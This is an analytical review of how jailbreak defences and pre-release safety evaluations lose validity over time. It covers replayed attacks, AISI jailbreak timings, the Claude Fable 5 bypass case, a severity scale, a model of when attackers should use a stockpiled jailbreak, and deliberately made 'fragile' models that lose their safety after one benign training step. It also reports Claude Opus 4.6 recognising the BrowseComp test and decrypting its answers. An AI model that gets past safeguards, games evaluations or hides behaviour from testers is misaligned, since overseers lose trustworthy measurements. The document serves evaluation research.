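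Replaying attacks from other generations also hid a drop in robustness. Fresh attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 19.0% on its predecessor, but replayed attacks succeeded on Gemma 3 at most 6.7% of the time. Gemma 3 did worse than its predecessor in all three runs of the search, although three runs are too few for statistical significance. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) likewise concludes that robustness sometimes rises and sometimes falls between versions.

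Safety training can't explain most of the failures in Mitra's replays. Attacks evolved on later generations also rarely worked on Gemma 1, with success rates of 4.7% to 7.9%, and Google could not have trained Gemma 1 against attacks that did not yet exist. Most of the attacks probably failed because they suited only the model they were evolved on. A collection like this can lose much of its value as soon as a tester uses it on a different model, even if the collection is new.

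On Gemma 4, replayed attacks succeeded less often than plain harmful requests, which succeeded 4.6% of the time. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) similarly reports that some systems gave fewer unsafe answers to known jailbreaks than to the same requests without them. The paper suggests that developers may increasingly set up their systems to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak. A low success rate for known jailbreaks shows that the model recognises them, but new ones might still work.

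Many published attacks keep working. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 of them as programs and tried each on ten models. Twenty of the attacks succeeded at least half the time on six or more models. This result probably differs from Mitra's partly because a program can tailor its prompt to each model, whereas a stored prompt stays the same. If so, a collection of attack methods should age more slowly than a collection of prompts.

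Failure-First, a research programme that tests AI systems with hostile prompts, compared jailbreaks from different periods. On a small Llama model, none of five role-play prompts from 2022–23 worked, while two of five from 2025 did. On a small DeepSeek model, three of five from each period worked. These samples are too small to show a trend, since an attack that works 45% of the time would fail five times in a row about one time in 20. Larger tests, with 64 prompts from 2022 to 2025, found almost no successes on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

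In a later report, Failure-First estimates that a typical jailbreak's success rate against new models halves every 6 to 18 months. At that rate, an attack that once worked 80% of the time would work 10% to 40% of the time after 18 months. The estimate is a guess, because the report doesn't derive it from repeated measurements.

### When the grader or the settings change

An attack can also seem to fade because testers have changed how they count success. The first version of Mitra's paper counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success, and replayed attacks succeeded 49% to 52% of the time on Gemma 1. The revised version also required the answer to be harmful, which reduced the figure to between 4.7% and 7.9%. Comparing an old result under the first rule with a new one under the second would show a large improvement in safety even if the model's behavior had not changed.

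Graders that look for keywords can be badly wrong. Failure-First's keyword grader classified 75% of attacks on GPT-5.2 as successful, but a language model that read the answers found no successes. The keyword grader had misclassified GPT-5.2's long, structured refusals as help. The same grader can therefore become less accurate as models change their style.

JailMeter's trend depends on its grader too. Huang and colleagues reported that the full grader agreed with human judges on 97% of their test answers, and that the smaller version they used for the 12 models agreed on 95%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders on the same answers, and three did better than JailMeter. Mu ran JailMeter with a different underlying language model and did not test the smaller version, so the comparison doesn't refute the trend. It does show that a grader's accuracy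 can change with the model that runs it.

Whether a jailbreak works can even depend on the current date, which chatbots often receive in their hidden instructions. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) took 786 jailbreak prompts that had worked on a small Llama model with the date set to 26 April 2026, and reran them on the same model with other dates. For one family of attacks, the success rate ranged from 58% to 93% across plausible dates.

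Part of that drop would have occurred anyway. A model's answers depend partly on chance or small details, so a collection of prompts chosen because they worked once will include some that worked by luck, and these tend to fail on a second try. This applies to any archive of successful jailbreaks. Researchers can measure the effect by rerunning the archive on the original model, with the same grader and settings, before crediting the rest of the decline to a newer model's safety.

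## How soon new jailbreaks are found and fixed after a release

Few developers publish the dates on which jailbreaks of their models were found and fixed. The most consistent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where one team has attacked many companies' models and recorded how much work it took to break them.

### How long experts take

By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden requests almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

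The table gives the time an expert needed to develop a universal jailbreak, which was far longer for some models than for others. The five-hour figure for the slower provider comes from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies, who leads the team.

| What differed | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release date | Older model: 10 minutes | Model released six months later: over 7 hours |
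| Provider | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Type of request, same model | Other misuse: 10 minutes | Biological misuse: 5 hours |
| Access | Model that users can download: 20 minutes | Model on the developer's servers: 5 hours |

Of two models released six months apart, the newer one took an expert 40 times as much effort to jailbreak, because the expert had to invent a complicated attack instead of reusing a public one. The two attacks succeeded on 98% and 89% of biological requests.

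AISI chose each pair to illustrate a difference, so the table doesn't give an average rate of progress. It does show that the time to first bypass can vary with the type of request, even for a single model. One model took 30 times as long to break for biological requests as for other harmful ones, because developers concentrate their protections on a few kinds of misuse. A user who posts a jailbreak on release day and a company that reports strong safeguards may therefore both be right if they are describing different kinds of requests.

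More capable models aren't automatically harder to break. In a public contest to attack AI agents, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the models' resistance. AISI attributes most of the improvement to the money and staff some companies have put into safeguards.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from May, reports that AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. According to Penligent, a security vendor summarising OpenAI's system card, AISI then found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

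The six hours that AISI spent on GPT-5.5 aren't directly comparable with the seven hours for the 2025 model, because the GPT-5.5 jailbreak was for hacking and the earlier one was for biological misuse. The attackers had also improved. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. A model that took seven hours to break in 2025 might therefore take less time today, even if unchanged. In February 2026, AISI also introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

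Developers report progress as refusal rates rather than as the time needed to find a jailbreak. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement against attacks OpenAI already had, but it doesn't show how long an expert with a new attack would need to jailbreak the model.

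### From hours of work to days on the calendar

Seven hours is one working day for an AISI expert, but the number of days between a release and the first bypass depends on when someone with the right skills starts looking, how many others are looking, and whether they share what they find.

Many people try to jailbreak a popular model as soon as it is released. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks, and participants spent over 1,000 hours on it. If 1,000 people each tried for an hour on the evening of the release, they would roughly match that total. Hall, of the bug-bounty firm 0DIN, says its community alone has tens of thousands of researchers.

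Automation also speeds up the search for jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a red-team study of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, covers four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. It came out on 16 June, one week after Fable 5's release, and Anthropic had withdrawn the model on the fourth day. Unless the researchers had early access, they had about three days to run their attacks on Fable 5.

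But hours of work by different people aren't directly interchangeable. A thousand beginners trying the same public tricks mostly repeat each other, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop the attack its expert found. Developers may also close real attackers' accounts after noticing repeated attempts, which would spread the same hours over more days.

Once somebody publishes a working method, jailbreaking takes almost no effort. For example, AISI's jailbreak took ten minutes because other people had already discovered the weakness, which was most of the work.

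### Claude Fable 5 from release to repair

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to a small group of organisations Anthropic trusts. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a classifier is triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

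According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testing organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the weeks before the release. Neither they nor the bug bounty participants found a universal jailbreak, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. At launch, Anthropic warned that it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them at scale.

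Within two days of Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also argued that Pliny had talked the model out of its own refusals, which has long been possible with nearly every chatbot, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse.

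At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order did not explain the government's concern. Four days later, Hall blamed Pliny's viral jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later attributed the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

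Anthropic had seen a demonstration by the evening of the order. It called the bypass narrow and described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic showed her the White House's report on the jailbreak. She concluded that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs (quoted in Willison, 2026). She said Anthropic was not paying her.

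Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had already complained about the original restrictions. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

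Amazon found this bypass at most three days after release, although Anthropic's account doesn't give the exact date. Counted from the order, the repair took at most 18 days. Anthropic has said that it can often adjust a classifier within 1 to 10 days, and part of the 18 days may have gone to negotiations and government testing of the new safeguards. Users could exploit the bypass for at most three days, because the model was offline while Anthropic worked on the repair. Antivirus vendors could not switch off their customers' computers while they wrote a signature.

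The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report. It doesn't show how well the classifier blocks altered versions of it, which are harder for a retrained filter to catch than close copies of a known attack. Anthropic also gave no figure for the extra false alarms, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from recognising the technique rather than from blocking more requests overall.

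### Which claims the bypass refuted

Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction meant to keep Fable 5 from creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days." Anthropic says its safeguards did what it had promised, and who is right depends on which claim is being judged.

The bypass was consistent with Anthropic's statement that testers had found no universal jailbreak. Amazon's method unlocked one kind of task, and the statement covered only what testers had found, not whether a universal jailbreak existed. Anthropic could still report on 30 June that nobody had found one, but that is weaker evidence than it appears because the public had been able to use the model for only three of the 21 days since its release.

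One of Anthropic's outside testers also reported that Fable 5 had complied with none of the tester's harmful single-message requests for help with planning a cyberattack, developing an exploit or evading defences, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques. This is still an accurate record of the test. But the test had little chance of finding the problem that Amazon's researchers found, however many jailbreak techniques the tester added, because it used openly harmful requests and the researchers made requests that looked like routine maintenance.

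Hall's 11 jailbreaks that worked on the first day don't contradict the test either, because the tester tried only cybersecurity requests and Hall doesn't say what kinds of request the jailbreaks unlocked.

Anthropic had also said that its classifiers covered exploitation, and the bypass did reveal a failure there. In July Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. Its low-risk category includes finding flaws that other models can already find. The classifiers often block requests in this category only as a precaution. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and a jailbreak that gets no further than the margin counts as minor. Exploit development, however, is in a high-risk category that the classifiers are meant to block. By that standard, the demonstration code was a more serious lapse than the vulnerability reports, which were minor.

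Anthropic's best argument that the whole bypass was minor is that weaker models could do the same things. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so an attacker would have gained little from these particular answers.

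The comparison is less informative about what else the technique could have produced. A weak model can match a jailbroken model's answer to a request for an easy exploit, but that doesn't show what the jailbroken model would do with a request for a hard one. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, and that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. Both statements come from the company whose product was under investigation. Moussouris's opinion is more independent, though Anthropic chose her and supplied the document.

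Nothing suggests that Fable 5's safeguards weakened between 9 and 12 June, so any claim the bypass disproved was already false at release. The case is evidence about gaps in pre-release testing, not about how fast a correct result goes out of date.

### A scale for severity

Fable 5's time to first bypass depends on what counts as a bypass. If any known jailbreak counts, it was less than a day. Pliny's jailbreak came after about two days and Amazon's within three, and no universal jailbreak had appeared by the end of June. The US government and Anthropic had no agreed standard for which of these should count, so Anthropic began drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

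The draft has rules for scoring each of its four factors:

- **Capability gain:** the comparison is with existing tools, including other AI models. The top score is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth:** a technique scores higher the more tasks or targets it works on, and zero if it works on only one vulnerability.
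- **Ease of weaponization:** the score is higher the less skill and effort an attacker needs.
- **Discoverability:** a public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

The sum of the scores determines the jailbreak's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if one particular output is dangerous in itself, if a fix will take a long time, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

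Under these rules, Amazon's bypass would probably be rated CJS-0 if reviewers accept Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. A government that had agreed to the scale in advance might have asked for that comparison before ordering a suspension.

The scale has a drawback for measuring time to first bypass, because two of its four scores change with events outside the model. Capability gain falls as other tools improve, and discoverability rises when somebody publishes the technique. A jailbreak could be CJS-1 when a researcher reports it and CJS-2 a week later because it leaked. Anyone measuring the time from release to the first jailbreak at or above a given level would need to have jailbreaks scored as of a set day, perhaps the day of discovery.

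The scale also affects when repairs start. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The promise does not cover the time between receiving a report and confirming it, so Anthropic set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### Reports after Fable 5's return

When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks. It has also loosened its biology classifier, spending several weeks rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier to block fewer harmless requests, then checking that it still generally caught harmful ones. A jailbreak count from June would therefore no longer describe the current biology safeguards, even if attackers had learned nothing since.

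Of the known jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue, 130 worked on Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8, compared with 11 on the newer Fable 5. Hall calls 11 a minimum because the suspension cut the test short, and 0DIN expected the count to rise afterward. Some of the drop probably reflects better safeguards, but old attacks can also fail on a new model for other reasons, as they did in Mitra's tests.

The later public reports are harder to connect with Fable 5. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 21 October 2026) describes a long conversation that got the older Claude Opus 4.6 to plan a campaign to discourage Americans from voting. The resulting 11-page document proposed 135 convincing fake personas and 3,000 further accounts. Opus 4.6 had already been public for months, but the article gives no reason to think the method was new, and it might have worked on the day of release.

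The most recent report concerns a jailbreak called Inception, which asks a model to imagine one fictional scenario inside another. The CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, made it public on 25 April 2025 in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Cullen, who wrote the notice, reported that various affected companies had changed their services to block it.

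*Anthropic* (iGuRu.gr, 2026), an article published on a Greek technology site on 5 December 2026, reported that a researcher had told Anthropic about two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, including one called Inception, and that the company had marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's IPO, the researcher tried Inception again with the same prompts, and it worked. The researcher also says Anthropic did not answer later messages.

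If that is correct, a public technique still worked at least 18 months after its publication. The article names the product only as Claude, so the two tests may have involved different models. Anthropic may never have fixed the problem, or it may have fixed one model and released another without the fix. Antivirus products lost detections in a similar way when vendors replaced old signatures. One person's retest isn't enough to tell which happened, but it shows why a repair date should mean that somebody has retried the attack, not only that a company has closed the report.

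### Dated cases of bypass and repair

The table combines these cases with earlier ones from OpenAI and xAI.

| System | Release | Bypass | Repair | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several chatbots (Inception) | Various | Public on 25 April 2025 | Vendors changed their services, but a researcher says it worked on Claude in late 2026 | CERT Coordination Center, iGuRu.gr |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | US government testers, after release | Within one business day | OpenAI |
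| xAI model | Not stated | Reported to xAI in October 2025 | Automated reply only | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| GPT-5.5 | System card dated 23 April 2026 | April 2026, after six hours of work | Several updates, final version unconfirmed | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 (known jailbreaks) | 9 June 2026 | Same day | None reported | Hall |
| Claude Fable 5 (Pliny) | 9 June 2026 | Within two days | Anthropic disputes the bypass | SecurityWeek |
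| Claude Fable 5 (Amazon) | 9 June 2026 | By 12 June | New classifier by 30 June | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 | 2026 | In every round of testing before release | OpenAI blocked the reported attacks before release | Penligent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before June 2026 | Reported on 21 October 2026 | None reported | Stokel-Walker |

Approximate repair times after release are available for only two cases, ChatGPT Agent (about a day) and Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 (up to 18 days). An average of the two would mean little, because cases between the extremes are probably missing. Companies tend to publicise quick repairs, and researchers tend to publicise reports that companies have ignored.

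The bypass dates have a similar problem. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, experts found jailbreaks in hours of testing, and OpenAI worked on repairs with them. Those cases show that jailbreaks existed, but not how long the public would have taken to find one, or whether the public found one after the repairs. OpenAI says that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, blocks it and tests again, and that its automated search for new ones continues after release. The company could therefore compile the dates when jailbreaks were found and fixed, which outsiders lack.

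In 2004, AV-Test got much better data for computer worms by timing vendors' responses itself instead of relying on their accounts. A tester could make a comparable measurement for AI by trying a newly reported jailbreak on the public system every day until it stopped working, then at longer intervals in case it started working again. The tester would need the developer's permission and would need to keep the prompts private.

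Jailbreaks in models that people can download may never be fixed, which would leave no repair time to measure. AISI points out that a developer can't patch a jailbreak in a model it no longer hosts, and that users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off its filters. A corrected version helps only against people who choose to install it, and attackers have good reason to keep the old one.

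### Jailbreaks that attackers keep secret

The table only includes jailbreaks that someone disclosed. Pliny posted screenshots, and researchers report jailbreaks for money, publication or public safety. A criminal who finds one has good reason to keep it secret, because disclosure makes a fix more likely. The first bypass may therefore have come earlier than the first public one, for example on day 2 rather than day 60.

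Attackers may wait a while before using a jailbreak. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* considers someone who has found a strong jailbreak and can use it now or save it for a more capable model. The jailbreak would be more valuable on a better model, but the developer may fix the weakness first.

Suppose the chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every *h* months. Suppose also that using it today is worth one unit, and that its value rises by one unit each time the models' capability doubles, which takes *τ* months. After a wait of *Δ* months, the expected value is

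*U*(*Δ*) = 2^(−*Δ*/*h*) × (1 + *Δ*/*τ*).

The first factor shrinks with time and the second grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

*Δ*\* = *h* / ln 2 − *τ*,

or zero if the result is negative. The essay takes 4.3 months as the doubling time, from measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. At that pace, an attacker should use a jailbreak immediately if its half-life is under about three months. With a half-life of six months, the best wait is just over four months. With a half-life of a year, it is 13 months, and waiting almost doubles the expected value.

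These results depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong. In the formula, an attacker uses a jailbreak only once, but a careful attacker might use it a few times now without the developer noticing and still have it later. Several attackers may know the same method, which gives each a reason to act first. The value of misuse could also level off, or grow faster than it does in the formula. The half-life of a secret jailbreak is the hardest quantity to measure, since researchers can't track attacks they don't know about.

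The closest evidence is an estimate by Ablon and Bogart, cited in the essay, that a secret software vulnerability survives for a median of about five years before somebody discovers and discloses it. Jailbreaks probably don't last that long, because developers replace their models and classifiers much more often. Still, according to the essay, some well-funded groups are fairly likely to be stockpiling jailbreaks, as others stockpile software exploits. If so, today's public attacks make current safeguards look stronger than they are, and a more capable model could face its strongest attacks soon after release because attackers had already prepared them.

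Anthropic's severity scale gives little weight to a jailbreak known only to one criminal group. The jailbreak scores low on discoverability because it is hard for anyone else to obtain, even though the people most likely to misuse it already have it. Reviewers could raise the severity level, but only after they learn that the jailbreak exists.

A developer that discovers a jailbreak can partly trace its earlier use by searching old conversations, much as Bilge and Dumitras searched old download records. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to investigate new jailbreaks. It deletes almost all of it afterward, so a search would usually reach back only a month. If attackers had used a jailbreak for about ten months, the average for zero-day attacks in Bilge and Dumitras's study, Anthropic's records would miss about the first nine months.

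## Changes in use and in the model after testing

A pre-release evaluation can become misleading even if nobody finds another jailbreak. People think of harmful uses that testers did not try, and they learn to get more out of the same model. Developers also change systems after testing them. If a model recognises a test and behaves differently during it, the result may already be wrong on the day of release.

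### Misuse that testers did not expect

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it in November. If it was the first such campaign, anyone designing a test before then had no known case to copy and had to imagine one.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users and surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

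The cyberattacks among them suggest that a test can measure the wrong thing. Anthropic considers the risk from AI greater across an attack as a whole than in the part that worries many commentators, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), because attackers can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. Suppose a break-in takes a team 40 hours, four of them spent on the exploit. A model that can't write exploits but cuts the other 36 hours to six would let the team attack four times as many organisations in the same time. A test of exploit writing would correctly find no added danger from exploits, but it would miss the danger from the time saved elsewhere.

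Safeguards have a similar limit. Claude Fable 5's classifiers do not cover influence operations or surveillance, which fill two long chapters of the 2026 report, so a good score for the classifiers is little evidence that they prevent such misuse. Apart from one case of copying, none of the reported misuse involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. This is weak evidence that the newer safeguards work, because the public had access to Fable 5 for little more than two of the nine months.

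For misuse, the equivalent of signature lag would start with the attacker's first harmful request. For the espionage campaign, that period ended in mid-September 2025. Finding when it began requires old records, like the download histories that Bilge and Dumitras searched.

Outsiders learn of new misuse later than the developer does. They learned of the espionage campaign about two months after Anthropic detected it. The 2026 report came out on 10 September, at least ten days and at most just over nine months after the operations it describes were disrupted. Another developer relying on these reports could not have added the new patterns to its own tests before publication.

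Antivirus testing had the same problem when criminals moved from viruses to other malware. The WildList consisted of self-replicating programs, so a perfect score on it remained accurate but applied to a shrinking share of the threats.

### Getting more out of the same model

A capability evaluation measures a model together with the tools and computing time the testers gave it. They may let it search the web or run code. They may also use an agent framework, a program that calls the model repeatedly, shows it the results of its actions and lets it try again. Someone with a better framework or more computing time may get the same model to do things it failed to do in the test.

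Long tasks are especially sensitive to this. Suppose an attack has *n* steps, the model completes each with probability *p*, and the framework allows *k* attempts at every step. If the attempts are independent, the chance of completing the whole attack is

[1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*]^*n*.

A model with a 70% chance of success at each of ten steps completes all ten about 3% of the time if it gets one attempt per step. With two attempts per step, the same model succeeds 39% of the time, and with three, which takes at most 30 attempts in total, 76%. OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-5.6 relied partly on the finding that its models could not complete autonomous attacks against hardened targets. If a model fails such a test because of occasional errors at many steps, a better framework, such as one that retries failed steps, could quickly overturn the result.

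The calculation assumes that the model notices when a step has failed, that the failure doesn't alert the target, and that a second attempt has an independent chance of success. If the model can't do one of the ten steps at all, its success rate stays at zero however often it tries, unless a person or another tool supplies that step. An evaluation can distinguish a step the model sometimes fails from one it can't do only if it reports success at each step, rather than just the overall failure.

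Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. The International AI Safety Report states that attacks using hidden hostile instructions succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would have had about a 6.7% chance of success, so a test that allowed only one attempt would have made the model look far safer.

A model's score can rise after release even if people haven't learned to use it better. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, and its answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and software discussions, where a model can come across them while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) also reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Answers obtained this way would raise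 the score without showing skill at web research, though decrypting them shows another ability that a safety tester would want to know about. New questions can help testers distinguish research skill from access to the answers.

Antivirus testing has no close counterpart to this, because an antivirus product does not become more dangerous as its users grow more skilled. The nearest comparison is with packers, which let people with little skill reuse old malware, but a packed program still does only what its author wrote it to do.

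### Matching a test result to the system in service

An evaluation also stops applying when the developer replaces the system. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* checked whether outsiders could notice this from the public documents of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them for others. Fully linking an evaluation to the model being served would require a precise name for the evaluated version, a matching name that users can see in the service, and a clear account of which changes lead to new tests or narrow the old claims. None of the 13 had all three.

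*Silent Updates*, which applied a similar standard to nine developers, shows where test results can't be traced to the released version. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but doesn't match these names to the dated versions in its programming interface, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic comes closest to meeting the standard, because it names a fixed version and says that it evaluated the one it released. However, some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, and outsiders can't check that the service runs the version Anthropic names.

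Developers' change notices don't give enough information to tell whether a test result still applies. Only two of the nine developers mark which changes affect safety, and none of the seven that run a chatbot says which dated version it uses. DeepSeek's release notes show that the system behind "deepseek-chat" changed about every two months, so a test result recorded only under that name would soon have described an older system.

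The same model can also differ between hosts. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter that OpenAI's own interface lacks, and hosts may store a model's numbers at different precision to save computing power. Hosts may also keep offering a model after its developer retires it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

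The 13-provider audit included four small experiments on live systems. Behaviour varied with the type of response, where the model ran, the language and the date. One experiment repeated its measurements over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. The researchers could not trace the differences to particular causes because the providers had not linked the live systems to specific evaluated versions.

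These audits show that outsiders can't verify whether a provider is serving the system it tested. They don't show that the systems have changed, and a provider with poor documentation may be serving exactly what it tested. The audits also used much the same criterion and probably covered many of the same companies, so their agreement adds little evidence. Outsiders could instead test the service directly, but six of the nine developers in *Silent Updates* have terms that could restrict independent benchmarking.

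Antivirus products changed far more often than AI models do, yet researchers could go back to old versions, as Oberheide and colleagues did with McAfee's signature files. Users of an AI model that runs on its developer's servers have no such file. The problem is technically solvable, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each model version by a fingerprint of its contents and keeps old versions available.

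### When a harmless update undoes safety training

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no black-box test of a model, however thorough, can guarantee that the model will behave after one small, harmless update. A black-box test examines only a model's answers, not its weights, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts.

They start with a set of forbidden pairs, each made up of a question *x* and an answer *y* that the model must not give. A model passes if it never gives *y* in reply to *x* for any pair in the set. Its weights *θ* then change by a single step of ordinary training on some data *V*:

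*θ*₊ = *θ* − *α*∇*L*(*θ*; *V*),

where *L* measures the model's error on the data, ∇*L* gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and *α* is the size of the step. The model is robust to *V* if it passes after the step as well, whatever the size of *α*. The theorem holds even for a tester who can ask unlimited questions, because two models can give identical answers to everything and still respond differently to training.

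A model with two weights shows why. Its output is *w*₂ × *w*₁ × *x*. One version has both weights equal to 1, and another has *w*₁ = 10 and *w*₂ = 0.1. Both give the same output for every input, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart. Each version then takes one training step on an input of 1 towards an output of 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01. In the first version, both weights become 1.01 and the output rises from 1 to 1.02. In the second, *w*₁ barely changes, but *w*₂ doubles to 0.2 because its gradient is ten times as large as in the first version, and the output rises from 1 to 2.00.

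Bakman and colleagues then built language models with this weakness. They trained small Llama and Mistral models to behave well before any further training, but to misbehave after one training step on 32 harmless examples from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives the share of safe answers to AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests, before and after one training step on different harmless data.

| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly (general instructions) | After GSM8K (mathematics) |
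| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, ordinary | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama, made fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral, ordinary | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral, made fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the ordinary one. Its collapse afterwards depended on the data and the size of the update step. A step on mathematics problems did much less damage than one on general instructions. With a step a tenth as large, the researchers could not produce a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them afterwards.

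The researchers had to train this weakness in deliberately, and they don't claim that it commonly arises by itself. The ordinary Llama model hardly changed, while the ordinary Mistral model went from 15% unsafe answers to 21% after the mathematics step. That loss of safety is modest, but it came from one harmless adjustment. Real updates involve many more steps, so we can't tell from the ordinary models' results how much a typical update reduces safety.

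The theorem rules out a guarantee about future versions. A developer can still test the updated model, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt a result for a model whose weights stay fixed. But a developer should not assume that a result still holds after an update merely because the update had nothing to do with safety.

Antivirus products can stop detecting malware they used to catch, much as AI models can lose safeguards when they are changed after testing. In both fields, the change may have been made for another purpose, and only retesting the old cases will reveal the loss.

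### Systems that learn while people use them

When a model has separate versions, testers can at least name the one they tested. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers a system whose weights change continuously as it learns from its users. A chatbot that remembers a user's name is different, because it looks the name up and its weights stay the same. Someone can delete a harmful document from a chatbot's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful behavior from a model's weights.

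The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from every correction. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them are security professionals with a legitimate purpose. If the assistant learns to satisfy its users, it may gradually refuse less often, even if nobody attacks it. After six months its weights differ from those the testers examined, and there is no obvious day on which the test result stopped being valid.

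Frequent retesting would help, but the system could learn from the tests and get better at passing them without getting safer. The essay suggests limits on how far a system may drift from its evaluated state before someone must test it again. It gives no measured rate at which evaluations lose validity, and in January 2026 it described large-scale learning of this kind as still some way off for the most advanced models.

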